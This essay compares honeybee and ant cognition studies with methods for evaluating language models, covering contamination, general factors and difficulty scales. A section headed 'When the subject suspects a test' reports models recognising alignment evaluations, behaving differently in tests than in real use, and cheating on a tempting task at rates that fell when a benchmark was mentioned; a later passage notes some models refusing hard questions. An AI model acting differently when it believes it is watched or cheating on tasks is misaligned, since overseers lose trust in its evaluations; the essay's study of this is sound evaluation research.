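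Hu and Frank knew some of their test material had been public before the models were trained. They considered this a minor concern because they were comparing two methods on the same material and had no strong reason to think memorisation would help one more than the other. This argument is reasonable for comparing methods, but an evaluator measuring a model's capability can't rely on it, because memorisation could raise both scores.

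The closest equivalent to a bee kept indoors is a model with public training data, such as Pythia or OLMo, two of the families in Hu and Frank's study. Researchers can search the data for the test questions and similar ones. They can't do this with most leading models, so they have to write new questions after training ends and keep them private.

### Runs and individuals

Evaluators often run a model many times on the same test. The runs can differ because the model's word choice is partly random, but they all come from one subject, like repeated choices by one bee.

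Suppose *m* separately trained models each take a test *r* times. Let *B* be the standard deviation of the models' underlying scores, and *W* the standard deviation between runs of the same model. The standard error of the average score, which measures its uncertainty as an estimate for models of that kind, is

SE = √(*B*²/*m* + *W*²/(*mr*)).

If *B* is 10 percentage points and *W* is 5, running one model 100 times gives a standard error of about 10 points, while running five models once each gives 5 points. More runs of the one model would hardly help, because they reduce only the part of the error that comes from *W*.

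Whether this matters depends on the claim. Bee researchers want to draw conclusions about honeybees in general, so they need to test many bees. An evaluator who wants to know about one particular model already has the whole population, so *B* drops out. Repeated runs then show how consistent the model is, and the main uncertainty may come from the choice of questions. But the result can't support a general claim about language models.

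The same distinction, between variation across individuals and variation within one, matters in comparisons with people. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks. People's answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time on average, but only 45% of the time on a benchmark about whether remarks are supportive, where chance was 50%. This disagreement reflects differences between people, whereas the spread of one model's answers over 117 runs reflects that model's consistency, even if the two distributions look alike.

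### When the subject suspects a test

In December 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as it should, for instance by giving it a chance to break a rule. Insect research has no clear counterpart to this problem. A bee can learn that a feeder is empty and stop visiting it, but researchers don't have to account for the bee guessing the purpose of the experiment.

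Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates awareness from invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is in a test. In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs of test awareness connected to a specific choice or action, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

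Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six succeeded less often in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose had opposite effects.

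In the other experiment, from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment.

The wording of the added line may reconcile the two. The line described the environment as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", which both mentions a test and hints at its purpose. Fable 5.2 may have responded to the hint, as Hsu and Arnesen's results would suggest. Repeating the experiment with a line about a benchmark that measures speed would help to show whether it did.

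For tests of ability, the greater danger is probably that the model misjudges the purpose. A model that mistakes a reasoning puzzle for a test of caution may decline to answer. Evaluators can avoid this by stating the purpose, except when testing how a model behaves unprompted. In that case, they can make the setting more realistic. AISI built a simulated workplace for a coding agent, which substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. OpenAI's *predicting llm safety before release by simulating deployment* starts from real past conversations with identifying details removed.

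### When is an allowance legitimate?

Most of these adjustments tend to raise a model's score. Taken too far, they would make a claim of ability impossible to refute, because a defender could blame any failure on the format, the instructions or the model's suspicions. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo would score each subject under the set-up that suits it best, though they acknowledge that testers can never be sure they have found it. Trying more set-ups also makes a lucky pass more likely. A model that only guesses may pass in one of ten formats, just as one of ten guessing bees may pass. The evaluator should therefore choose the format with one set of questions and score the model on another.

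Millière and Rathkopf worry more about the opposite error. They use "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence, and "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model's method can't be general if it differs from the human one. A model that has learned an unusual method that works for any numbers can add, unlike one that has memorised a table of sums. The same standard applies to the bees in the above-and-below task. Checking only the lower shape is a narrow method, whether bees or people use it, because it would fail with a new reference shape.

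The two papers can be combined into a workable rule. Millière and Rathkopf argue that an allowance should remove only a demand that lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo add that an interface must not give away or hide information about the task. Addressing the worry about refutation requires a third condition, which neither paper states. Whoever proposes an allowance should predict its effect in advance and give up the excuse if the score doesn't rise.

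The table applies this combined rule to some examples.

| Allowance | Ability claimed | Legitimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Blue stars in place of violet ones | Comparing sizes | Yes, since the bee must still compare them |
| Commas in long numbers | Arithmetic | Yes, since the sum is the same |
| More time for working | Reasoning without a time limit | Yes, if the evaluator reports the amount |
| Naming the concept behind a grid puzzle | Finding the rule | No, since it gives away part of the answer |
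| Explaining how to win a game | Working out the goal | No, since the goal is what the model must find |

The shuffled-alphabet puzzles are a harder case. Lewis and Mitchell took the GPT models' lower scores as evidence against a general ability to make analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models couldn't do reliably without a programming tool. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet, so keeping track may not lower their scores.

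An evaluator could test this reply with the third condition, printing a number beside each letter of the shuffled alphabet. This would remove most of the counting without revealing any answers. If the models then did as well as with the ordinary alphabet, Webb and colleagues would have a strong case. Counting would no longer be a good explanation if the models still did much worse.

Looking inside a model can also provide direct evidence of hidden competence. In research on small networks learning a form of arithmetic, the networks did poorly on new sums because memorised answers were still interfering with a general method they had already formed. But Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find patterns inside a network that contribute little to what it does.

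Evaluators should judge people's errors and a model's errors by the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions the habit of dismissing people's grammatical errors as slips while counting a model's errors against its competence. An evaluator can discount any error shown to have a cause other than a lack of competence, whether a person or a model made it, or test both under matched conditions and count every error.

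Uneven allowances can also distort a measure of generality. If an evaluator spends weeks finding a good format for mathematics but uses the first format that comes to mind for spatial puzzles, the model may look uneven because the evaluator put more effort into mathematics. Reporting each score with and without allowances would show how much of the unevenness remains once every task has had the same attention. The score without allowances is also useful because people who use the model may not know which format suits it.

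## Combining many tests: is there a general factor?

Researchers give the same individuals a set of different tests, called a battery, and check whether those that do well on one also tend to do well on the others. A single test, however fair, can't show how evenly a subject performs across different kinds of task.

According to *A Modular Mind?*, a study of seven primate species, test results support a general ability if the same individuals do best at everything, and a modular mind, with separate abilities for separate jobs, if different individuals do better in different areas.

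### From correlations to a factor

Early in the 20th century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. He attributed this to a single underlying quantity, *g*, for general intelligence.

Suppose a school gives four tests and finds these correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| | Arithmetic | Memory | Puzzles |
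|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Memory | | | 0.30 |

A single hidden quantity could produce all six numbers. Each test has a loading, λ, which measures how closely its scores follow that quantity. If nothing else connects tests *i* and *j*, their correlation is

*r*ᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ.

Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for memory and 0.5 for puzzles reproduce the whole table. Psychologists call the hidden quantity a general factor. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance the factor explains. The four squares average 43.5%, which is the share the factor explains across all four tests.

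When a battery of animal tests produces a general factor, that factor typically explains around 40% of the variance, according to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*. Some batteries don't produce one. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that the results for song sparrows required two factors. One factor was also not enough for chimpanzees.

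A factor summarises correlations but does not explain what causes them. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports a common factor in dogs, but says it is "only a statistical construct" until researchers validate it.

### Three tasks for honeybees

Finke, Scheiner and colleagues (2023), in *Individual consistency in the learning abilities of honey bees*, gave bees three tasks. In simple discrimination, one colour or odour brought sugar and another didn't. In reversal, the two swapped roles. In negative patterning, two stimuli each brought sugar on their own but not together.

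Separate groups of bees worked with colours or odours, either flying freely or in a harness. Each free-flying bee took six to eight hours and received a percentage score from unrewarded tests. Harnessed bees took less time, but each was scored only as a learner or non-learner, based on one presentation of each stimulus.

*Visual learning performance in free-flying honey bees* (Kuklovsky, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues, 2026) repeated the free-flying colour experiment with 30 new bees. The table shows the correlations from all five experiments.

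| Experiment | Bees | Discrimination and reversal | Discrimination and patterning | Reversal and patterning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flying, colours | 33 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Free-flying, odours | 22 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Harnessed, colours | 140 | Not calculated | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Harnessed, odours | 89 | Not calculated | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Free-flying, colours (2026) | 30 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

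Performance on simple discrimination correlated significantly with performance on both reversal and patterning wherever Finke and colleagues could calculate the correlation. Reversal and patterning never correlated significantly with each other. The researchers suggest that some bees may specialise in one of these two skills. They also say that a general factor might have a small effect, which noise and small samples could have hidden.

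### The same data, a different conclusion

*Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the raw data from the two free-flying experiments of 2023. It found one general factor in each, which explained 46.8% of the variance in the colour experiment and 52.3% in the odour experiment. The "law" is the psychologist Christopher Chabris's 2007 prediction that measures of cognitive ability would correlate positively in any species with a structured nervous system.

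The two papers therefore disagree about the same 55 bees. One reason is that Finke and colleagues judged each pair of tasks separately and gave weight to the lack of a significant correlation between reversal and patterning. The colour experiment had only 27 bees for that comparison because it excluded bees that had failed the simple discrimination. With 27 bees, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be significant, so the experiment would usually miss a true correlation of 0.25.

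All five correlations in the table's last column are positive. Weighted by the number of bees in each comparison, they average about 0.21, with a rough 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.35. Reversal and patterning are probably related, but weakly.

This supports Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues, but their factor analysis adds less than it seems to. Four tests give six correlations to explain with four loadings, so a one-factor model can turn out to be wrong. Three tests give three correlations and three loadings, so the model can usually fit them exactly whatever the truth is. For the colour experiment, the loading of simple discrimination follows directly from the first row of the table:

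λ² = (0.53 × 0.42) / 0.25 = 0.89, so λ = 0.94.

Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues report this loading. For odours, the same formula gives about 1.2, which is impossible because a loading can't exceed 1. They report 0.997. The correlations from 2026 would also require a loading above 1.

When a loading is that close to 1, the factor is practically the same as the score on that test. Bees that were better at simple discrimination were also better at the other two tasks, but the correlations can be explained without a broader ability. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues note the high loading and suggest that a "primordial" form of general ability may dominate in bees. Skill at associative learning would explain the high loading equally well.

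They also report that the colour and odour factors match perfectly, with a similarity of 1.00. But this measure tends to be high when all the loadings are positive. For example, a factor with three equal loadings would have scored 0.95 against the colour factor.

Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues stress that other researchers need to replicate the result, and they recommend larger samples and more kinds of task, such as spatial memory. With a fourth task, researchers could also test the one-factor model.

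### Do bees specialise by sense or reward?

The full title of the 2023 paper refers to "cognitive specialization within sensory and reinforcement modalities", meaning that a bee may learn well through one sense, or from one kind of reward or punishment, but not another. Each bee in that study used only one sense and was always rewarded with sugar, so evidence for this specialization has to come from other studies.

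In *Evidence of cognitive specialization in an insect*, Finke, Baracchi and colleagues (2021) first gave 17 bees a new pair of black patterns to tell apart on each of three days. Correlations between scores on different days ranged from 0.62 to 0.70, so some bees were consistently better than others.

Another 18 bees learned a simple visual discrimination and a relational rule, which was to choose either two items one above the other or two items side by side. Success on the two tasks correlated at 0.64, so the simple task predicted performance on the relational rule about as well as on another simple task the next day.

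A third group of 18 bees learned one visual and one odour discrimination. The correlation was 0.31 and not significant, and Finke and colleagues concluded that learning ability doesn't carry over between senses. The sample is too small to support that firmly. A 95% interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.68, which includes both zero and a correlation as strong as the one within vision. Two earlier bumblebee studies also had conflicting results on whether good visual learners learn odours well.

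Trade-offs would be better evidence of specialisation, because a general factor predicts positive correlations between all the tests. The 2023 paper cites two trade-offs in honeybees. Junca and colleagues found one between learning from reward and learning from punishment, and Tait and colleagues found one between learning odours and learning landmarks.

### Other reasons for doing well on every task

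A bee that is more motivated by sugar might try harder at every task that rewards it with sugar. Finke and colleagues (2023) argue that motivation can't have played a major role in their results, because it would have produced positive correlations between all the tasks. But all the correlations they calculated were positive, though some were too weak to be significant.

Kuklovsky and colleagues tested this explanation more directly. After the learning tasks, they touched each bee's antennae with water and then with increasingly strong sugar solutions, and counted how many made it extend its proboscis. The counts did not correlate significantly with any of the three learning scores. This is evidence against motivation as the explanation, but most bees responded to nearly every solution, which left little variation to analyse. The experimenters had also kept only bees that returned for the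 whole procedure, so the least motivated had probably dropped out.

Differences in sensory acuity could explain some of the correlation between colour tasks, because a bee with sharper colour vision could do better on all of them without being a better learner. The correlation between discrimination and patterning was 0.42 in free-flying bees, which had to tell apart very similar colours in both tasks, and 0.18 in harnessed bees, which saw much more distinct colours. We would expect this difference if acuity mattered, although the cruder scoring of harnessed bees could also have lowered their correlation. Acuity explains the odour results less well, because the odour tasks correlated even though the odours were easy to tell apart.

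The 2021 study did not control the bees' ages, though it excluded bees with damaged wings. Learning can decline as foragers get older, so a mixture of young and old bees could produce positive correlations across all the tasks. Experimenters could avoid this by marking bees when they emerge as adults and testing them at the same age.

*A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* (van Horik, Langley and colleagues, 2019) reports on 111 pheasants raised under the same conditions and tested at the same age. The birds learned to choose between green and blue and between yellow and pink, with a reversal for each pair. One factor emerged from the four tasks. Because all four involved associative learning, van Horik and colleagues called the factor *a* instead of *g*. This seems the right name for the bee factor too, until someone tests bees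 with a more varied battery.

The pheasant study reports that its factor explains 36% of the variance, but this figure is not comparable with the bee figures. The calculation behind it would give 25% even for four completely unrelated tests. Averaging the squared loadings, as in the bee analysis, gives only 17.5%. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020) warns that such methods can give spurious results if applied incorrectly.

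### General factors across language models

Language models produce much stronger general factors than bees do. Ilić and Gignac reported a common factor across models in 2024, and asked in their paper's title whether it indicates "artificial general intelligence or achievement". Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, confirmed the pattern with 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

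Haznitrama and colleagues call this a "general capability" factor, but they also see it as a weakness of current evaluation, because it suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

Differences in model size could explain much of the general factor. In a school with pupils aged 4 to 16, reading, arithmetic and long jump would all correlate strongly, because older children do better at all three. The correlations would be much weaker within a single class. Similarly, a sample that mixes small, lightly trained models with very large ones will probably show a strong factor.

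Suppose *L* is the standard deviation of the models' overall levels, and *S* is the typical amount by which a model's score on one test differs from its own overall level. If these differences are unrelated, the correlation between any two tests is

*r* = *L*² / (*L*² + *S*²).

A low *S* means that each model performs about equally well across the tests, which is generality if the tests are equally difficult. The correlation also depends on *L*, as these invented figures show.

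| Sample of models | *L* | *S* | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and large together | 20 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Similar in size, equally uneven | 3 | 10 | 0.08 |
| Similar in size, much more even | 3 | 4 | 0.36 |

The models in the last row are the most general, but their factor is much weaker than the one in the first row.

Species of bee might show a similar effect. Collado, Montaner and colleagues (2021), in *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees*, tested 120 wild bees from 16 species and found that species with larger brains were more likely to learn which coloured strip carried sugar. They used only one task, but if larger-brained species also did better on other tasks, a battery given to a mix of species could produce a general factor even if none existed within any single species.

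Shared training data could strengthen the factor too. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers know which benchmarks their customers look at. A developer that adds better science and programming material may raise several scores at once. Models from the same developer are also not fully independent, so the effective sample size is probably much smaller than 156.

An evaluator could reduce these problems by training models of the same size with the same amount of computing power but different mixtures of data. This would be closer to testing bees of the same age from one hive. A strong factor in that sample would be harder to attribute to size, although better data could still raise every score.

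### Why a factor doesn't make any one system general

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* describes a sample of individuals and doesn't measure the generality of any one of them. If every model in a sample were equally good at everything, their scores would not vary, so there would be no general factor.

Correlations also miss weaknesses that all the subjects share. If every model scored 40 points lower on images than on text, the correlations would be the same as if the models did equally well on both. A task that every subject fails can't correlate with anything, so if no honeybee can put five items in order, adding that task to the battery would not weaken the bees' general factor.

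Haznitrama and colleagues gave models adapted versions of three human psychological tests and found large differences among the scores of single models. In one test, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses points for reopening boxes it had enough information to rule out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when given only images of the boxes and 0.99 when also given a text description. In another test, models completed patterns of shapes. Their scores on the image version were almost unrelated to their average on the standard benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.09.

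They tested only ten models, and newer ones have since replaced them. But GPT-5's two scores are uneven in a way that a factor across models can't show. A measure of generality has to capture this unevenness within a single system's results.

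## Scoring on a graded scale that does not depend on humans

A system that can order five names but not fifty has reached its limit on that kind of task. If it can order five names but can't match two pictures, its abilities may be uneven, provided the two tasks are equally difficult. An evaluator therefore needs a scale of difficulty to measure generality, but a scale based on what people find hard will build human strengths and weaknesses into the result.

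### Fixing the difficulty in advance

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic difficulty. Intrinsic difficulty depends on properties of the task, such as the number of items to remember. Extrinsic difficulty depends on how other subjects did, so it changes when different subjects take the test.

AI Impacts describes an experiment in which Macquart and colleagues trained ants on rules that can be ranked by intrinsic difficulty. The ants walked through eight chambers, each with two doors, one of them blocked by clear plastic. They practised until they followed a sequence of turns correctly at least 75% of the time, and the experimenters then added two chambers to see whether the ants would continue the sequence. Ants that had learned to turn the same way every time chose correctly 95% of the time,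 compared with 72% for ants that had learned to alternate left and right, and 43% for those that had learned two lefts followed by two rights. If the last figure counts single choices, it is no better than guessing. Anyone could have ranked these rules before testing an ant, because each takes longer to state than the one before.

The other bee and ant experiments suggest further ways to make a task harder by known amounts. The versions for AI models are proposals.

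| What increases | Insect result | Version for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Honeybees remember a sample for about five seconds | More unrelated text between the sample and the options |
| Number of items | Honeybees match two or three items but have trouble with four | Longer lists to match or put in order |
| Length of the rule | Ants continue simple sequences of turns better than complex ones | Sequences that follow longer rules |
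| Steps hidden from view | Most bumblebees moved a ball towards a flower they could no longer see | More moves between the last sight of the goal and reaching it |
| Distance of transfer | Honeybees carry a matching rule from odours to colours | A rule taught in text and tested on images |

Distance of transfer is the least reliable of these, because bees sometimes found an apparently small change harder than a large one. Delay and number of items are easier to measure but have different units. Nobody knows how many extra items are as hard as five more seconds of delay, so an evaluator can't yet put both on one scale without further assumptions.

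### Reading capability and generality from a curve

Once the tasks are in order, the evaluator can plot one system's success rate against difficulty. This plot, called the agent characteristic curve, usually starts high and falls as the tasks get harder. Capability is the area under the curve, so a system that passes every task up to level 3 and none above it has a capability of 3.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, define generality by how much a system's results vary among tasks of the same difficulty:

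γ = 1 / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₘ²)

Here σₕ² is the variance of the system's results on the tasks at level *h*, and *m* is the number of levels. If tasks are scored pass or fail and the system passes a proportion *p* of the tasks at a level, the variance at that level is *p*(1 − *p*).

Suppose a test has six levels with ten tasks at each. One system passes every task at levels 1 to 3 and none above. Another passes five out of ten at every level. Both score 50%, and the variance across all 60 tasks is 0.25 for both. But the first system has no variance within any level, so its within-level variances sum to 0 and its generality is infinite. The second has a variance of 0.25 at each of the six levels, so its variances sum to 1.5 and its generality is 0.67.

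A system that passes only level 1 also has infinite generality under this formula, and so does a system that fails everything. Evaluators therefore have to report generality alongside capability. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo give the example of one system that is perfect up to level 5 and another that is perfect up to level 2. Their generality is the same, but the first can do everything the second can and more.

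The formula also ignores the order of the levels. A system that failed levels 1 to 3 and passed levels 4 to 6 would have infinite generality too, although missing all the easy tasks is a strange way to be general. The 2021 paper fixes this by measuring how far a system's successes are from a clean cut-off. If ψ(*h*) is the success rate at difficulty *h*, then

Ψ = ∫ψ(*h*) d*h*, *M* = ∫*h*ψ(*h*) d*h*, *S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²).

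Ψ is capability, *M* gives more weight to successes on harder tasks, and *S* is the spread. Generality is 1/*S*. The table applies both definitions to five invented systems, treating each level as one unit wide.

| Tasks passed at levels 1 to 6 | Score | Capability | 2018 generality | 2021 spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 3 | Infinite | 0 |
| 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 50% | 3 | 1.25 | 1.41 |
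| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 50% | 3 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 | 50% | 3 | Infinite | 4.24 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 17% | 1 | Infinite | 0 |

The third system in the table may have no ability, since guessing between two options would give the same results. Correcting each success rate for lucky guesses, as Cohen's kappa does, would reduce its capability to 0. The ants' 95% would become 90%, and their 72% would become 44%.

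Even if the tasks can't be passed by guessing, a system could score five out of ten in two ways. It might always pass the text tasks and always fail the image tasks, or it might pass each task about half the time. Running every task repeatedly would show which. At each level, the first system would average 100% on some tasks and 0% on others, while the second would average close to 50% on every task, with almost no variance between tasks. The 2018 formula would give the second system a very high generality, which fits the idea of evenness even though the system is unreliable. The 2021 formula uses only the average at each level, so it would give both systems the same generality. An evaluator should therefore also show the results for each kind of task.

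Neither formula can correct for a narrow choice of tasks. If all ten tasks at each level involve matching colours, a clean curve shows only that the system is consistent at matching colours. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warn that adding many small variations of one problem especially distorts the measure of generality, because a system can specialise in those variations.

### People, rats and programs

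Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo analysed about 40 learning programs on Atari games and 23 programs from a video-game competition. Ability had almost no correlation with generality when they took difficulty into account (−0.16 and −0.03). Without difficulty, the more able programs had more uneven results (correlations of −0.68 and −0.84 between ability and evenness), which would have suggested that they had advanced by specialising. The difficulties were extrinsic, so adding other programs to the analysis could change them.

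The 2021 paper used intrinsic difficulty for most of its examples. It also rescaled generality to run from −1 to 1. A system that succeeds on every task up to some difficulty and fails every harder one scores 1, and a system that does equally well at every difficulty scores 0. A negative score means the system did better on harder tasks.

When 496 people traced routes through mazes, their average score was 0.31, but about 13% scored below zero. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance between people, yet some individuals were very general. A group can therefore lack a strong general factor even though some of its members are general.

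The researchers also gave letter series to 48 people and 12 programs. Two programs looked for arithmetic progressions in the letters. They solved some difficult series of that type but missed easier ones with other patterns, so they had high capability but lower generality than most people. In an image-recognition test, people and macaques were right more than 60% of the time on all the easiest images, but none of the six neural networks were.

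Ten rats had to tell a new odour from ones they had already smelled, with up to 72 odours to remember. Most scored low on generality because their success hardly depended on the number of odours. The low scores may reflect a poor choice of scale more than the rats' ability. If a rat finds 60 odours no harder to remember than ten, the number of odours is the wrong measure of difficulty. When success barely changes along the scale, an evaluator should check the scale before calling the subject's ability uneven.

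### C-test ONE and difficulty in bits

Bits could be a common unit of difficulty for different tasks. In the 1990s, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado developed the C-test, in which the subject continues a series of letters. The difficulty of a series depends on the shortest program that generates it and how long that program takes to run. In two examples from Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, "a, d, g, j" continues with "m" and has a difficulty of 9, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" continues with "g" and has a difficulty of 12. The second series is harder because it interleaves two patterns.

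Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, introduces a successor called C-test ONE. Its rules are written in ordinary language instead of a programming language, and a fixed language model, the reference machine, measures their difficulty. For a visible sequence *x*, the difficulty is

*Kt* = min over *p* of [*c*(*p* | *x*) + log₂ τ].

Here *p* is any description that lets the reference machine continue the sequence correctly, and τ is the number of tokens it processes in doing so. The value of *c* depends on the probability the machine assigns to the description after processing the sequence. Each token adds −log₂ of its probability, so a token with a probability of 1/2 adds one bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 adds ten. If the description with the lowest *c* has a *c* of 40 bits and the machine needs 1,024 tokens to apply it, the difficulty is 50 bits.

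This number is the logarithm of the effort needed to find a description by search. Someone testing descriptions in order of probability might have to try about 2ᶜ of them, running each for τ steps. Every extra bit doubles that effort. Some sequences need no description because the machine continues them correctly without help, and the easiest of these have a difficulty of about 8 bits.

Another language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote the rules. One example was the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols, which begin H, H, L, B, B, C. The test shows enough of each sequence to rule out other simple rules that would continue it differently. For instance, "a, b, b, c, c" would be too short, because the next letter could be "c" if each letter appears one more time than the last, or "d" if every letter after "a" appears twice.

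Of 151 sequences, 51 passed all the checks with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine. Hernández-Orallo gave these 51 to twelve other language models, which had to produce the next five terms without a mistake. The correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that success always fell as difficulty rose. For individual models, it ranged from −0.37 to −0.75.

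A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted curve crosses 50%. This was roughly 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, and 87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The scale is logarithmic, so the nearly twofold difference doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol is twice as able in any everyday sense.

The result is strong for a scale that doesn't use anyone's test scores, but simpler measures also did quite well. The length of the original rule in characters, for example, had a correlation of −0.68 with success. Bits had a larger advantage over length in predicting how the six strongest models did on the harder half of the sequences (−0.48 against −0.31).

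Some Claude models refused to answer certain questions, often difficult ones, and Hernández-Orallo counted refusals as failures. This could have exaggerated the link between difficulty and failure, but the correlation was still −0.79 when refusals were treated as missing data.

C-test ONE measures capability on one kind of task, continuing sequences, so it can't show how evenly a model performs across different kinds of task. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a possible next step.

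### How far C-test ONE depends on people

The scale doesn't use human scores, but it still depends on human knowledge because its reference machine, Qwen, learned from human writing. "The kings and queens of England" is a simple description for Qwen because people have written so much about them, but it would be useless to a bee. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the test is in English and dominated by Western culture.

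He also tried Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning as reference machines in place of Qwen3-14B. The twelve models ranked in nearly the same order with all three, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. Abilities came out about 1.46 times as high with Qwen3-8B as with Qwen3-14B because changing the reference machine changes the unit of measurement. But all three machines learned from human text, so their agreement can't show what would be difficult for a machine without that background.

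A reference machine also has an advantage on its own scale. When Hernández-Orallo tested Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning on 28 sequences that both could certify, each machine's successes followed its own difficulty values more closely than the other machine's. The effect was clear for Qwen but small for Phi. He advises against scoring a reference machine on a test it helped to build.

A simpler reference machine would suit insects better. The original C-test used a very small programming language, and a similar language with instructions for "left", "right" and "repeat" could measure the complexity of the ants' turn sequences in bits. An AI model could take the same test. Nobody seems to have done this, and the ant results cover only three rules, so it is unclear whether complexity in bits would predict ants' mistakes as well as it predicts language models'.

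### The case for a human standard

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually compare AI with people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as an AI at least as skilled as a well-educated adult across the same range of abilities. The paper divides ability into ten areas based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities derived from large numbers of mental tests. Each area contributes up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

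Those models are now old, but their scores show that a total can leave out large differences between areas. GPT-5, for example, had full marks in two areas and zero in another.

The paper defends its standard by calling the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that this approach draws on a century of work on test construction and names a precise comparison group. The standard also requires ability across the whole profile, so a developer can't claim AGI from a few excellent scores. But the definition doesn't make clear whether a system must act on its own initiative or only answer when prompted.

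*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without using the literature on human tests, which already defines the term. It also discusses *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, which separates depth of performance from breadth across tasks. This is close to the distinction between capability and generality, and it shows that a framework for AGI doesn't have to combine the two in one score.

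A human standard is also the natural choice for some questions. An employer who wants to know whether a system can do an accountant's job needs a comparison with accountants. Other questions, such as who deserves more blame for an accident, have no correct answer apart from what people think. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 language models with people on 258 experiments, many of them on questions of this kind. For text experiments, the best models' answers explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers, while the answers of one half of the human participants explained 93% of the variation in the other half's. Such a comparison is a good measure of how closely a model resembles people, but a model could also score lower because it reasons better than they do.

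The main weakness of human tests is that they may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point to a small program from 2003 that scored relatively well on many IQ tests, though nobody would call it intelligent. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the opposite example of a dog, which would score nothing on a written intelligence test despite having some intelligence.

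Human norms also affect whether a system's abilities count as even. If a test sets each area's standard by what an educated adult can do, a system will look general if it has the typical human balance of abilities and uneven if it doesn't. Such standards are appropriate for measuring how close a system is to replacing people. An intrinsic scale is fairer for measuring generality in bees, language models and people alike, even if the available ones are still crude.

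### Today's models may pass everything

A frontier model would probably match three items, order five names and continue an alternating sequence on its first attempt. If every model passes every task, the test has a ceiling effect and can't distinguish between them. Burden notes that two systems that both score 99% on such a test may still have different capabilities.

An evaluator can keep the insect design and raise the difficulty by lengthening the list, adding more text before the choice or hiding more steps until the success rate falls below half. If the rate never falls that low, the test shows only that the model's capability exceeds the hardest level. C-test ONE has ten sequences above 190 bits, with the hardest at 380, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate is below one in three throughout that range. Newer models may do better, but the difficulty values would stay the same.

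A measure of generality should also keep its easy levels, because a strong system's failure on an easy task is a clear sign of a gap. Test designers usually remove questions that everyone passes, since those questions don't help rank anyone. But on a test of only difficult arithmetic progressions, the two letter-series programs would have looked better than most people.

### There may be no single "bee level"

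Animals make poor landmarks for scoring AI systems because an animal and a system can be good at different tasks. Honeybees can match odours and colours but fail to put five items in order. It would make little sense to place a system that did the reverse above or below the level of a bee.

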